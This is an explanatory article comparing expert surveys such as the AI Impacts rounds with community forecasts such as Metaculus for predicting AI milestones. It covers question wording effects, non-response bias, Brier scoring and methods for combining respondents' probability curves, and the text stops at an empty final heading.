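# Expert surveys and community forecasts of AI milestones: how the two methods compare

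## Two ways to forecast when AI will reach a milestone

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a milestone are mostly collections of human judgment. Milestones range from modest tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website from scratch, to doing all human work. People usually call the large ones "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a term with no agreed meaning. Each survey team and forecasting site uses its own definition, so a date for AGI means very little without that definition.

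Judgments about when AI will reach a milestone come mainly from expert surveys and community aggregates. In an expert survey, organizers question people they chose for their knowledge of AI. Usually each person answers once and nobody scores the answers for accuracy. A community aggregate is a single forecast that a platform computes from many people's forecasts. Anyone can submit a forecast and revise it later.

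Policy papers cite both expert surveys and community forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organization RAND, compares central estimates in the 2030s, from prediction markets and models of computing power, with a median estimate of 2047 from a large survey of AI researchers. Whether that gap reflects a disagreement between experts and community forecasters depends a good deal on how each kind of estimate is produced.

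### Asking experts

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, conducts the longest-running survey of this type. It asked AI researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to the *FAQ* on its methods, in 2023 the group wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Of these roughly 20,000 people, 2,778 replied, or about 15%. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk, so that strong views on AI risk would have less influence on who took part.

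Respondents received about $50 for roughly 15 minutes of their time, to raise the response rate. The payment didn't depend on how carefully they answered, and they won't be rewarded or penalized later for the accuracy of their forecasts.

To keep the survey short, the organizers showed most participants only a random selection of the questions, so each headline date is based on fewer answers than there were participants. In 2023, 1,714 people estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would arrive, meaning the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A question on "full automation of labor" (FAOL) drew 774 answers. FAOL is the point at which machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so skipped questions explain little of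 the gap between answers and participants.

A researcher who answered in October 2023 and changed their mind in November could not revise their answer. The next round goes to a new list of authors, some of whom may have answered before. The series therefore tracks the opinion of the field, at intervals of a year or more, rather than the opinions of individual researchers.

The argument for surveying AI researchers is that they know the technology first-hand, but knowing how to build something is a different skill from knowing when it will arrive. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues acknowledge this in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, their journal article on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, where they describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". AI Impacts advises readers to treat the answers as rough estimates.

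Sarma and colleagues raise two more concerns. First, forecasters have tended to predict that AGI is about 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were asked, though this finding comes from a small set of historical predictions. Second, people who expect little of AI may be less likely to work in the field, which would bias any sample of AI researchers toward expecting fast progress.

### Asking a crowd

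Metaculus is the open platform whose forecast dates for AI milestones people cite most. Users enter a probability or a spread of dates for a question and can change their forecast at any time. The site combines all the entries into a "community prediction". According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the site also scores its users and tracks their performance, which gives them a reason to return when news comes in. Accurate forecasters earn a place on its leaderboards.

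Each question needs resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether and when the event has happened. This worked well when Metaculus asked how full Italy's natural gas storage would be on May 15, 2026, according to a named industry database. The median forecast from 99 people was 54.7%, and the true figure was 54.26%. Each forecaster then received a score.

The AGI questions work the same way, except that forecasters get no feedback. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on January 18, 2020, and is scheduled to close on January 1, 2200. Someone who joined in the first week has waited more than six years for it to resolve. Sarma and colleagues credit Metaculus with strong calibration on the questions it has resolved, meaning that events the community puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. They also warn that skill on short, well-specified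 questions may not carry over to an event without precedent. That seems right, and it weakens the crowd's main advantage over the survey on the questions where people most want to use it.

Community forecasters differ from a survey sample in two more ways. They choose to take part rather than being invited, so they are people who find such questions interesting, and Sarma and colleagues suspect that they lean toward technologists with a certain outlook. They can also revise their forecasts but don't have to, so a forecast from 1,800 people may include some outdated opinions.

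Prediction markets are similar to community aggregates. People buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the crowd's probability, though a bet on a distant date ties up the bettor's money for years. Superforecaster panels fall between the two main methods. Organizers choose the members, as in a survey, but they choose people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, which were mostly about geopolitics.

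Some projects deliberately combine the two methods. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods. As in a survey, the panel members are experts, but the institute returns to the same people every month with new questions and asks for precise forecasts that events can prove wrong. Superforecasters and members of the public answer alongside them.

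### What a forecast of a date contains

A headline such as "AGI by 2047" gives one point on the full forecast, which is a cumulative distribution, a curve showing the probability that the milestone will have happened by each date. The curve starts near zero and never falls.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that a household robot will fold laundry as well as a person does by the end of 2030, a 50% chance by the end of 2035 and a 75% chance by the end of 2050. Her median date is 2035, because she gives the milestone a 50% chance of happening by then. Her quartiles are 2030 and 2050, and half of her probability lies between them. The last 25% covers the years after 2050 and may include some chance that the robot never arrives.

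Her curve is lopsided, with five years between the first quartile and the median and fifteen between the median and the third quartile. Forecasts of AI dates often have this shape, because an event that hasn't happened yet can't happen in the past but can be delayed almost indefinitely. The median alone, 2035, leaves out most of her forecast. She also gave a serious chance to the robot appearing by 2029 and to it still being missing in 2051, so either outcome would be consistent with what she said.

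The real forecasts are just as wide. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, the widely quoted figure. On Metaculus in February 2025, the median for "weakly general" AI was 2026, with quartiles of 2025 and 2029, and the community gave a 1.5% chance to dates beyond the end of the scale.

Each survey respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability instead of drawing a full curve. The organizers fit a smooth curve through each respondent's three points, then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgment by the analyst. So a survey's median date depends on the analyst's choices as well as the respondents' answers.

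### How to score a forecast

The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no forecasts. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who knows nothing about the questions can score 0.25 by answering 50% to all of them.

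Squaring the error rewards people for reporting the probability they actually believe. If someone believes the chance is *p* but reports *q*, their expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term depends on what they report, and it is zero when they report what they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% but says 90% to look bold worsens their expected score from 0.21 to 0.25, the same score as someone who knows nothing and answers 50%. A flat $50 payment gives no incentive either way.

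Scoring a date forecast requires picking a deadline, which turns the curve into a yes-or-no forecast. The laundry forecaster gave a 25% chance that the robot would exist by the end of 2030. If it does, she scores 0.5625, and if it doesn't, she scores 0.0625. The worse score, 0.5625, would prove little by itself, since events with a 25% chance happen one time in four. Telling skill from luck takes many resolved questions, and the arrival of AGI, under any single definition, provides only one.

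Forecasters' scores can be compared fairly only if the forecasters answered the same questions, because some questions are much easier than others. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow, where a perfect record isn't impressive. An outsider can score old survey answers this way once the forecast dates have passed, even though the respondents didn't expect to be scored.

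### The current headline dates

The table lists the dates people now cite most. The first two rows come from the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, the latest that Grace and colleagues' article covers. The middle row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Source | Date asked | Respondents | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
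| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 1,714 AI researchers | HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 774 AI researchers | FAOL: machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Expert panel (339 members in 2025) | AGI: commercial AI outperforms highly skilled professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
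| Metaculus | July 2026 | About 1,800 forecasters | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes a set of tests | September 3, 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | "General" AI: harder tests, including robotics | November 8, 2030 |

Some of these dates are outdated. AI Impacts has since published a newer survey round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle ends "sooner than we thought". Even that round is no longer recent, since Todd (2026) dates it to December 2024 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The Metaculus rows go out of date faster. In June 2026 the median for "weakly general" AI was June 23, 2028, almost ten months earlier than it had been only weeks before.

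The panel's median forecast of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100, a condition that is easy to omit when quoting the forecast. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. The unconditional probability therefore reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The panel's conditional probability is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so a straight line between the two puts the unconditional median at about 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years later than the conditional one. This estimate is rough because the 80% and the years are medians of separate answers.

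The earliest and latest rows are 89 years apart. The dates don't divide neatly into late expert forecasts and early crowd forecasts, since the widest gap between neighboring dates, 66 years, has expert forecasts on both sides. HLMI and FAOL come from the same survey in the same month and sound like nearly the same achievement, yet their medians are 69 years apart. Much of that difference may be a framing effect, a difference in answers caused by how a question is asked.

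The panel row is also odd because its date is three years later than the HLMI date, although two differences should make it earlier. The panel's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, which HLMI includes, and the institute asked its question two and a half years later, after a great deal of progress. Superforecasters who answered the panel's question in the same weeks gave a median of 2047, so in this case replacing AI experts with people chosen for forecasting skill changed the answer by only three years.

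Sarma and colleagues think Metaculus's need for checkable criteria narrows the target and so probably makes its dates earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions. This could explain much or little of the gap between 2030 and 2047. The same forecasters might still give early dates for HLMI, and the same researchers might give early dates for a list of tests. It is unclear how much of the 89 years comes from the definitions and how much from the choice of respondents, the wording, the aggregation method and the date of asking.

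## The AI Impacts surveys: how wording changes researchers' dates

At least one date from AI Impacts' newest survey, held in December 2024, already looks far too late. According to Todd, the median estimate for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026.

The 2022 and 2023 rounds offer better evidence on the effect of wording because the organizers wrote several versions of many questions and assigned them to respondents at random. Large random groups are alike on average, so when two of them give very different dates, the difference in the question is almost certainly the cause. Comparing their answers therefore gives some idea of how much of the spread in the headline dates could come from wording alone.

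### The people and the questions

In 2016 and 2022 the organizers invited authors from two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. Grace and colleagues compared authors from the new and old venues and found similar opinions, so the added venues probably don't explain why the predicted dates changed that year.

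The organizers announced the survey in advance and sent many reminders. They tested the questions on people who said aloud what they thought each one meant. Between rounds they made only small edits to task descriptions and added some new questions. Answers are so sensitive to wording that even a modest rewrite could shift them in a way that looks like a change of opinion.

Besides HLMI and FAOL, respondents gave dates for a list of narrow tasks. The 2023 list had 39, including folding laundry and writing a new song that listeners couldn't tell from a real Taylor Swift track. Each person saw four of them, so each task received about 250 estimates. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded labs could get AI to do it within a year, if the lab chose to try.

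The table gives the combined dates for the two broad milestones, as Grace and colleagues report them.

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

### Every task or every occupation

The gaps in the last column are very hard to defend. A job is more or less a set of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is difficult to name an occupation they couldn't do. FAOL should therefore arrive before HLMI or soon after it. If anything, the FAOL wording is the easier test to meet, since it requires only that machines *could be built* for each occupation. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gaps either, because respondents were told in both questions to think about feasibility and ignore adoption.

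*ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that machines won't beat people at every task in 2047 and then take until 2116 to automate the last occupations. Grace and colleagues agree that the result is surprising and write that they don't know the cause, though they point to some differences between the questions.

The HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. The FAOL question did not, so a respondent who worried about a world war could give a later date to allow for one. This could explain some of the gap, but to explain all of it, respondents would have to think such disruption quite likely. Suppose the FAOL group thought that, if science carried on normally, machines would have a 90% chance of being able to do every occupation by 2116. To bring the overall chance down to 50%,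 they would need to see a 44% chance of a disruption severe enough to delay this past 2116 (0.9 × 0.56 ≈ 0.5). The dates for a 10% chance are also ten years apart, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, even though disruptions would have had little time to happen in the first few years.

The order of the questions looks like a stronger explanation. People in the FAOL group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. The organizers then asked them to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and to give a date for it, before asking about FAOL. Each respondent already had a particular hard-to-automate job in mind, and FAOL can't arrive until the last occupation becomes automatable. HLMI also includes the hardest task, but the organizers hadn't just asked the HLMI group to think about it.

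Respondents may also understand "task" more narrowly than the definition intends. The LessWrong post suggests they think of something bounded and self-contained. Interpreting a scan is a task in this sense, while looking after a patient for ten years may not be. If respondents read the question this way, the two dates describe different achievements, and the gap is not entirely a framing effect, because it also reflects their opinions about how much of a job lies outside its separable tasks.

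The organizers would need another experiment to decide between these explanations. They could add the missing instruction to the FAOL question for a random half of respondents, or drop the occupation questions for a random half, and compare the dates the two halves give.

The answers are probably easier to sway because they are so rough. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, lists the median answers for full automation of labor as 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. People who answer in multiples of fifty years are probably giving an impression of "very far away", which a few preceding questions could easily change.

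The organizers also estimated the date in a third, less direct way, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If someone has worked in an area for ten years and thinks it has covered a third of the distance, it would need another twenty years at the same speed. In Grace and colleagues' analysis, the median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. The projection ignores acceleration, though 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there. But it also covers only one area of AI at a time, so it should come out earlier than a date for all areas. It therefore gives only limited support to HLMI as the better guide to what researchers expect.

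Anyone who quotes 2047 as "what AI researchers think" should also quote 2116, since the organizers don't claim to know which date better reflects their respondents' views.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

AI Impacts also tests a much subtler change. Half of the respondents get every timing question in a "fixed-probabilities" form, in which they estimate how many years it will take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get a "fixed-years" form, in which they estimate the chance that the milestone will have happened by each of three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.

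Someone with a settled view would produce the same probability curve whether asked for years or for probabilities. For example, a forecaster who thinks a laundry robot has a 50% chance of existing by 2035 would answer "2035" when asked for the year by which the chance reaches 50%, and "50%" when asked for the chance by 2035.

AI researchers as a group give inconsistent dates when the question is worded differently. In 2023 the fixed-probabilities group reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years (roughly 2040), and the fixed-years group after 34 (roughly 2057).

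The headline date of 2047 combines the two groups, so it depends on the organizers' decision to split respondents in half. The date would have been about seven years earlier if they had used only fixed probabilities, and about ten years later if they had used only fixed years. Either survey would have been respectable, and readers would have had no reason to suspect that the form of the question mattered.

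The effect is also consistent, with the fixed-years form giving later dates in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate survey from 2019 in which the fixed-probabilities form made timelines 57% shorter. Of the personal characteristics and survey features tested together, only the form of the question significantly predicted the length of people's timelines.

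It isn't clear why this happens, and the two explanations given here are guesses. The fixed-probabilities form is worded as if the chance will eventually reach 90%, which may push people who doubt that HLMI will ever arrive into naming a date anyway. Or people with no firm opinion may give cautious percentages when asked about a particular year, which would produce a late curve.

Nobody knows which form gives more accurate dates, because HLMI hasn't arrived. Combining the two is a sensible response to this uncertainty, but the combined date can be more accurate than both only if the true date lies between them.

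### How the dates moved

The HLMI date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, going from 2061 to 2060. It then moved earlier by 13 years in about fifteen months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The FAOL date moved later by 28 years between 2016 and 2022, and then earlier by 48 years.

Wording doesn't explain the 2023 shift, because the organizers asked the same questions in the same mix of forms as in 2022. To check, Grace and colleagues compared the two years' answers within the fixed-probabilities group alone, using a test that limits the influence of extreme answers. If opinion hadn't changed, differences as large as those they found would arise by chance about once in 10,000 times for HLMI and about once in 200 for FAOL. Even the later of the two HLMI forecasts from 2023, at 34 years, was nearer than the combined forecast from 2022, at 37.

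Still, the 13-year shift between rounds is smaller than the 17-year gap between the two forms of the question within a single round. The trend between rounds is therefore more trustworthy than any one date. The wording should bias answers similarly each time, so much of the bias cancels when rounds are compared.

The change was also uneven. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved only two years, from 2029 to 2027. Forecasts for the 32 narrow tasks that appeared in both rounds moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Some of this unevenness is unavoidable, since a date only a few years away can't move 13 years closer.

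Of the 18 tasks that respondents had dated in 2016, 15 had later dates in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although AI had made much progress in between. The dates could have moved later even if researchers had not become more pessimistic. The organizers kept the old tasks on the list whether or not they thought AI could already do them, and they fit each answer with a type of curve that gives zero probability on the day of the survey. A task that AI mastered in 2020 would therefore still get a date after 2023. Someone who answered "five years" in 2016 and "two years" in 2023 would have moved the date from 2021 to 2025 while thinking that the task had come closer.

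These comparisons are all between different groups of people, but Zhang and colleagues surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again. They wrote to all 352, heard back from 84, and could match 49 complete forecasts. These people answered the HLMI question with its 2016 wording, and their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076. Their estimate therefore went from 46 years away in 2016 to 57 years away three years later.

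The shift wasn't statistically significant, and with only 49 people it could easily be chance. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates, a group that tends to give earlier dates, were less likely to answer the second time. That might help explain why the panel's dates were late in both years, but it can't explain the change, because the same 49 people gave both forecasts. The result is too weak to show that researchers grew more pessimistic, though it does suggest that respondents don't hold firmly to the same date from year to year.

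Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new sample of authors in 2019 and got 2060, against 2058 for the 2016 answers when they analyzed both in the same way. The similar dates offer limited reassurance because Zhang and colleagues changed the definition of HLMI, which makes much of their data hard to compare, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The new definition required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is clearly an easier target than doing *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers, yet the date was no earlier.

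If both results are right, researchers barely change their dates when a milestone is made substantially easier, but give dates about seventy years later when "tasks" is replaced with "occupations". They are probably not weighing the definitions closely.

### Who didn't answer

The most common criticism of the survey is that 85% of invited researchers didn't take part in 2023. A commenter on Grace's summary of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. This is non-response bias, the error that arises when people who don't respond differ from those who do.

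Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied to this and other criticisms in the organization's FAQ on October 31, 2025. The 15% response rate is respectable by the standard of a 2003 analysis by Hamilton of 199 surveys, which Grace cites. The median response rate in that analysis was 26%, but surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect about 10%.

Responses can be biased even when the response rate is normal, so evidence about who didn't respond matters more than the rate. In 2023, about 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end of the survey, so few can have quit partway through because they objected to the questions. The most-skipped ordinary question asked AI researchers when their own occupation would be automatable, and 90% of those who saw it still answered. However, about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any.

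The organizers also looked up details of many people who hadn't replied. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate, but they make up only around a tenth of the field, so this had limited effect on the results. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates took part at 84% of the overall rate. Since they expect HLMI sooner, a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date than 2047. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that respondents had weaker citation records than non-respondents and were more likely to work at universities. The most prominent researchers, and those in industry, might therefore have given different dates.

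Some people do refuse because of their opinions. Grace estimates that they might account for 10% of non-respondents, based on what AI Impacts calls "a tiny informal poll", and considers the effect small. A rough calculation supports this. Of roughly 20,000 people invited, about 17,200 didn't respond, so 10% is about 1,700. Suppose all 1,700 would have given later dates than the typical respondent, and the other non-respondents stayed away for unrelated reasons, such as being busy. The true median would then be at about the 55th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received. That would move the date somewhat, but the calculation depends on the 10% estimate, which is uncertain because the poll was so small and informal.

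Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, the same as respondents overall. The overall figure therefore doesn't depend on people who took the survey because they were already worried. This is a convincing answer to the commenter about risk, but it is less useful for the dates, since someone can expect AI to arrive soon without worrying about it.

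Non-response seems to distort the dates less than wording does. The known differences between respondents and non-respondents are modest, and some would shift the dates in opposite directions, while changing the form of the question doubles the answer.

### Funders and untrained forecasters

Other critics suspect that the organizers slant the survey to please their funders. Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to flatter anyone, and that much of the money raised specifically for the survey goes to paying respondents. Grace argues that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce some on purpose. Outsiders can't check motives, so the stronger defense is that the organizers have kept the questions nearly the same since 2016. They also draw attention to results, such as the 2116 date, that cast doubt on their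 own headline date for HLMI, which a team promoting an early date would be unlikely to do.

The most important criticism of the dates is that AI researchers have no training in forecasting and no validated model to work from. Sarma and colleagues add that experts can't have a track record on AGI, since it hasn't happened, so it's hard to know how much to trust their probabilities. Grace largely accepts this but defends the survey for showing that some people who work in AI worry about catastrophe, which people used to deny. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, and Grace thinks the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is making the decision.

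Both replies are reasonable, but neither is a reason to believe the 2047 date. The survey is good at reporting what researchers think, which is all the claim about worry requires. A date is useful only if the researchers are also close to right.

### Tasks that have come due

The forecasts for narrow tasks are the obvious ones to check, because some of those tasks should have been achieved by now. In 2023 the combined forecast gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment processing website from scratch by 2028, and at least a 50% chance that by then it could fine-tune an open-source language model by itself, that is, train an existing model further for a particular purpose.

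The survey has no judge to decide whether either task has become feasible. The definition of "feasible" makes this harder to settle because it depends on what a leading lab *could* do within a year if it tried, so the lack of a public demonstration doesn't show that a task is infeasible. There is fairly strong indirect evidence that both tasks are feasible, though. Todd reports that by April 2026, AI succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, as measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A lab with a year to prepare could very probably have managed both the website and the fine-tuning by then.

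If so, both came more than two and a half years before the end of 2028. This is only weak evidence about the forecasts' accuracy. A 50% chance by 2028 allows a substantial chance of arrival in 2026, and a 50% forecast gets the same Brier score whether or not the event happens.

A fair test would wait until the 50% dates for all 39 tasks have passed, then count how many tasks AI could do by their dates. If the researchers are well calibrated, it should be about half. Checking only the tasks AI can already do makes any set of forecasts look too slow. Respondents gave all but six of the tasks at least a 50% chance within ten years, so most of the results should be in by 2033. The 39 outcomes won't be independent, though, because one burst of progress could let AI do a whole group of software tasks earlier than forecast.

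The same exercise could provide the first real evidence on which form of the timing question produces more accurate dates. Respondents dated the tasks in both forms, so someone could score the two groups separately as the tasks come due. Todd argues that nearly everyone has underestimated recent progress. If that holds for the tasks on the list, the people who named years should score better, since they gave the earlier dates. Better scores on these tasks would still be far from enough to justify trusting their date of about 2040 for HLMI.

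## How survey answers are combined into one date

The organizers calculated the HLMI date of 2047 from 1,714 sets of three numbers, and other reasonable methods give other dates. Adamczewski reran the calculation on the 2023 data with different choices at each step, and the results show which choices matter.

Grace and colleagues discarded up to about 1,350 of the nearly 17,800 answers to the timing questions before combining the rest. Most of the discarded answers were incomplete or gave probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible. They kept answers of "never" or "infinity" and entered them as 100,000,000 years.

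### Fitting a curve to three points

Half of the respondents named the years by which a milestone would reach set probabilities, while the other half estimated its probability by fixed years. The last fixed year also differed between questions. It was 40 years ahead for HLMI and 50 for FAOL, an inconsistency that began as a mistake in an earlier round. To average the two halves, the organizers had to fit a full curve to each person's answers. Respondents only typed numbers into text boxes and never saw these curves.

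The organizers use gamma distributions, a family of smooth curves that start at zero and rise toward 100%. Two numbers define each curve, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches along the time axis, so an analyst can make it pass through any two of a respondent's points but can't then control how close it comes to the third.

Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 150 years. She expects it fairly soon, but thinks it could take a very long time if current methods fail. The gamma curve through her first two points reaches 90% after about 35 years and is practically at 100% by year 150.

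The organizers pick the curve with the smallest squared error, Σ(*p* − *p̂*)², where *p* is the respondent's probability at each of the three points and *p̂* is the curve's. For this researcher, the curve through her first two points has a total error of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and the error would be the same if she had said 1,500 years instead of 150. Bending the curve toward her third point would add more than 0.01 to the error at the other two, so the best-fitting curve almost entirely leaves out her doubts.

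Adamczewski found that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor, and that when a curve matched only two of the three points, it always missed the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance by year 150 (odds of 9 to 1), but the fitted curve gave 99.98% (odds of several thousand to 1).

Log loss, −Σ[*p* ln *p̂* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p̂*)], is a better measure of error for this purpose. It grows without limit as the curve approaches 100% at a point where the respondent said 90%, so a close match at the other points can't make up for that error. Adamczewski also replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass exactly through all three points.

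Neither change makes much difference to the combined result. Adamczewski suggests that this may be because most of the original fits were acceptable, but admits to not fully understanding why. A rough calculation makes the small effect less surprising. If 15% of the curves were 20 percentage points too high at some date and the rest were right, the average would be only 3 points too high. If some of the curves were too low instead, the errors would partly cancel.

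### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

An analyst can draw all the respondents' curves on one chart, with years along the bottom and probability up the side. The analyst can then choose a year, such as 2050, and combine the probabilities the curves give for it. Or the analyst can choose a probability, such as 50%, and combine the years in which the curves reach it. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (Taylor and Meng, 2023) calls the first method vertical combining and the second horizontal combining.

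Averaging people's probabilities and averaging their years give different results when people disagree. Suppose one researcher is almost sure that HLMI will arrive around 2035, and another is almost sure that it will arrive around 2075. Averaging their probabilities gives a curve that climbs to about 50% near 2035, stays flat for decades and climbs again near 2075. Averaging their years gives a confident forecast of about 2055, a date that both of them consider very unlikely.

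*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that averaging years, or other forecast quantities, always gives a narrower forecast than averaging probabilities. That helps when averaging probabilities gives too wide a forecast, but it can also produce overconfidence. In 28 of the 49 expert-judgment studies examined in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, the forecast made by averaging quantities failed a standard test of statistical accuracy. Taylor and Meng found mixed results across subjects, so they recommend using past data to choose between the methods. HLMI has no past data, although the survey's narrow tasks could eventually supply some.

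Averaging years fails for the AI Impacts survey because a few people name extremely distant dates. Among respondents who named years, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, while the mean was 1,310 years. For FAOL, the median was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years. Roughly 390 people answered that version of the FAOL question, so three answers of "never", entered as 100,000,000 years each, would alone raise the mean to about 775,000 years.

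The organizers average probabilities rather than dates. Someone who says "never" counts as 0% at every date, so the result is the same whether the analyst records that answer as ten thousand years or a hundred million.

### How much weight to give extreme forecasts

A different weakness of averaging probabilities is that the mean hardly reflects very confident forecasts. For example, the mean of two forecasts of 1% and 10% is 5.5%. If the lower forecast falls tenfold to 0.1%, the mean drops only to 5.05%.

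The geometric mean of odds responds much more strongly to a change in a very low probability. To calculate it for two forecasts, an analyst converts each probability into odds, multiplies the odds, takes the square root and converts the result back into a probability. Probabilities of 1% and 10% correspond to odds of 1/99 and 1/9, so the combined odds are √(1/99 × 1/9) ≈ 1/30, a probability of about 3.2%. If the 1% forecast is changed to 0.1%, the combined odds fall to √(1/999 × 1/9) ≈ 1/95, a probability of about 1.0%.

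The geometric mean gives extra weight to a forecaster who assigns a very low probability, and whether that improves the result depends on whether the forecaster has good reason for doubt. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, argues that the plain mean is a better rule of thumb. If one expert is right and nobody can tell which one, the mean of their probabilities is exactly the right answer. A careless forecaster who adds zeros after the decimal point can also pull the geometric mean arbitrarily close to zero, but can't move the plain mean of a large group by much.

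Another objection in the essay is that the geometric mean of odds can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives every outcome 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. The median is further off, giving every outcome 25%, for a total of 75%.

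Some commenters on the essay replied that the median and the geometric mean of odds have both been more accurate than the plain mean on Metaculus questions. This is better evidence than a thought experiment, but the forecasts come from people who forecast regularly and are scored on their accuracy. Very low probabilities from AI researchers who answer a survey once may be less reliable.

The geometric mean of odds doesn't work on this survey because it can't handle forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the combined probability 0%, whatever the other answers are, unless one of them is 100%, which makes the result undefined. Such answers are common. When the organizers asked for the chance of FAOL within ten years, the median answer was 0%.

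Adamczewski tried to get around this by replacing extreme probabilities with milder ones, but the result depended heavily on the cutoff. The plain mean gave about the same result as a geometric mean that treats everything below 10% as 10% and everything above 90% as 90%. Those cutoffs discard a lot of information from a survey that asks when the chance will reach 10% and 90%.

### The median as an alternative

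Adamczewski settled on the median, the middle probability at each date. Its advantage is that taking the median probability at each date gives the same curve as taking the median date at each probability. If half the researchers think HLMI has at least a 40% chance of arriving by 2060, then the same half reach 40% by 2060, so 2060 is also the median year for a 40% chance. Adamczewski suspected this was a theorem, and *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* had already proved it under certain conditions.

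The same paper shows that the median is better calibrated than the mean when experts are independent and well calibrated themselves. This is little help here because AI researchers learn from the same results and from one another, and they can't all be well calibrated if their dates depend on the question's wording.

The mean and the median differ most at the ends of the curve. The median reaches low probabilities later and high probabilities earlier, so it looks more confident. The difference is largest for FAOL, where respondents' probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%. Under the organizers' method, the chance of FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because people whose curves stay near zero for centuries hold down the mean. They hold down the median only until they are outnumbered.

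The choice matters much less in the middle of the curve. Adamczewski found that both methods give very similar 50% dates for HLMI, and likewise for FAOL. The survey's use of a mean therefore probably explains little of the gap between its headline dates and those on Metaculus, which takes a median weighted toward recent forecasts.

### Choosing the headline

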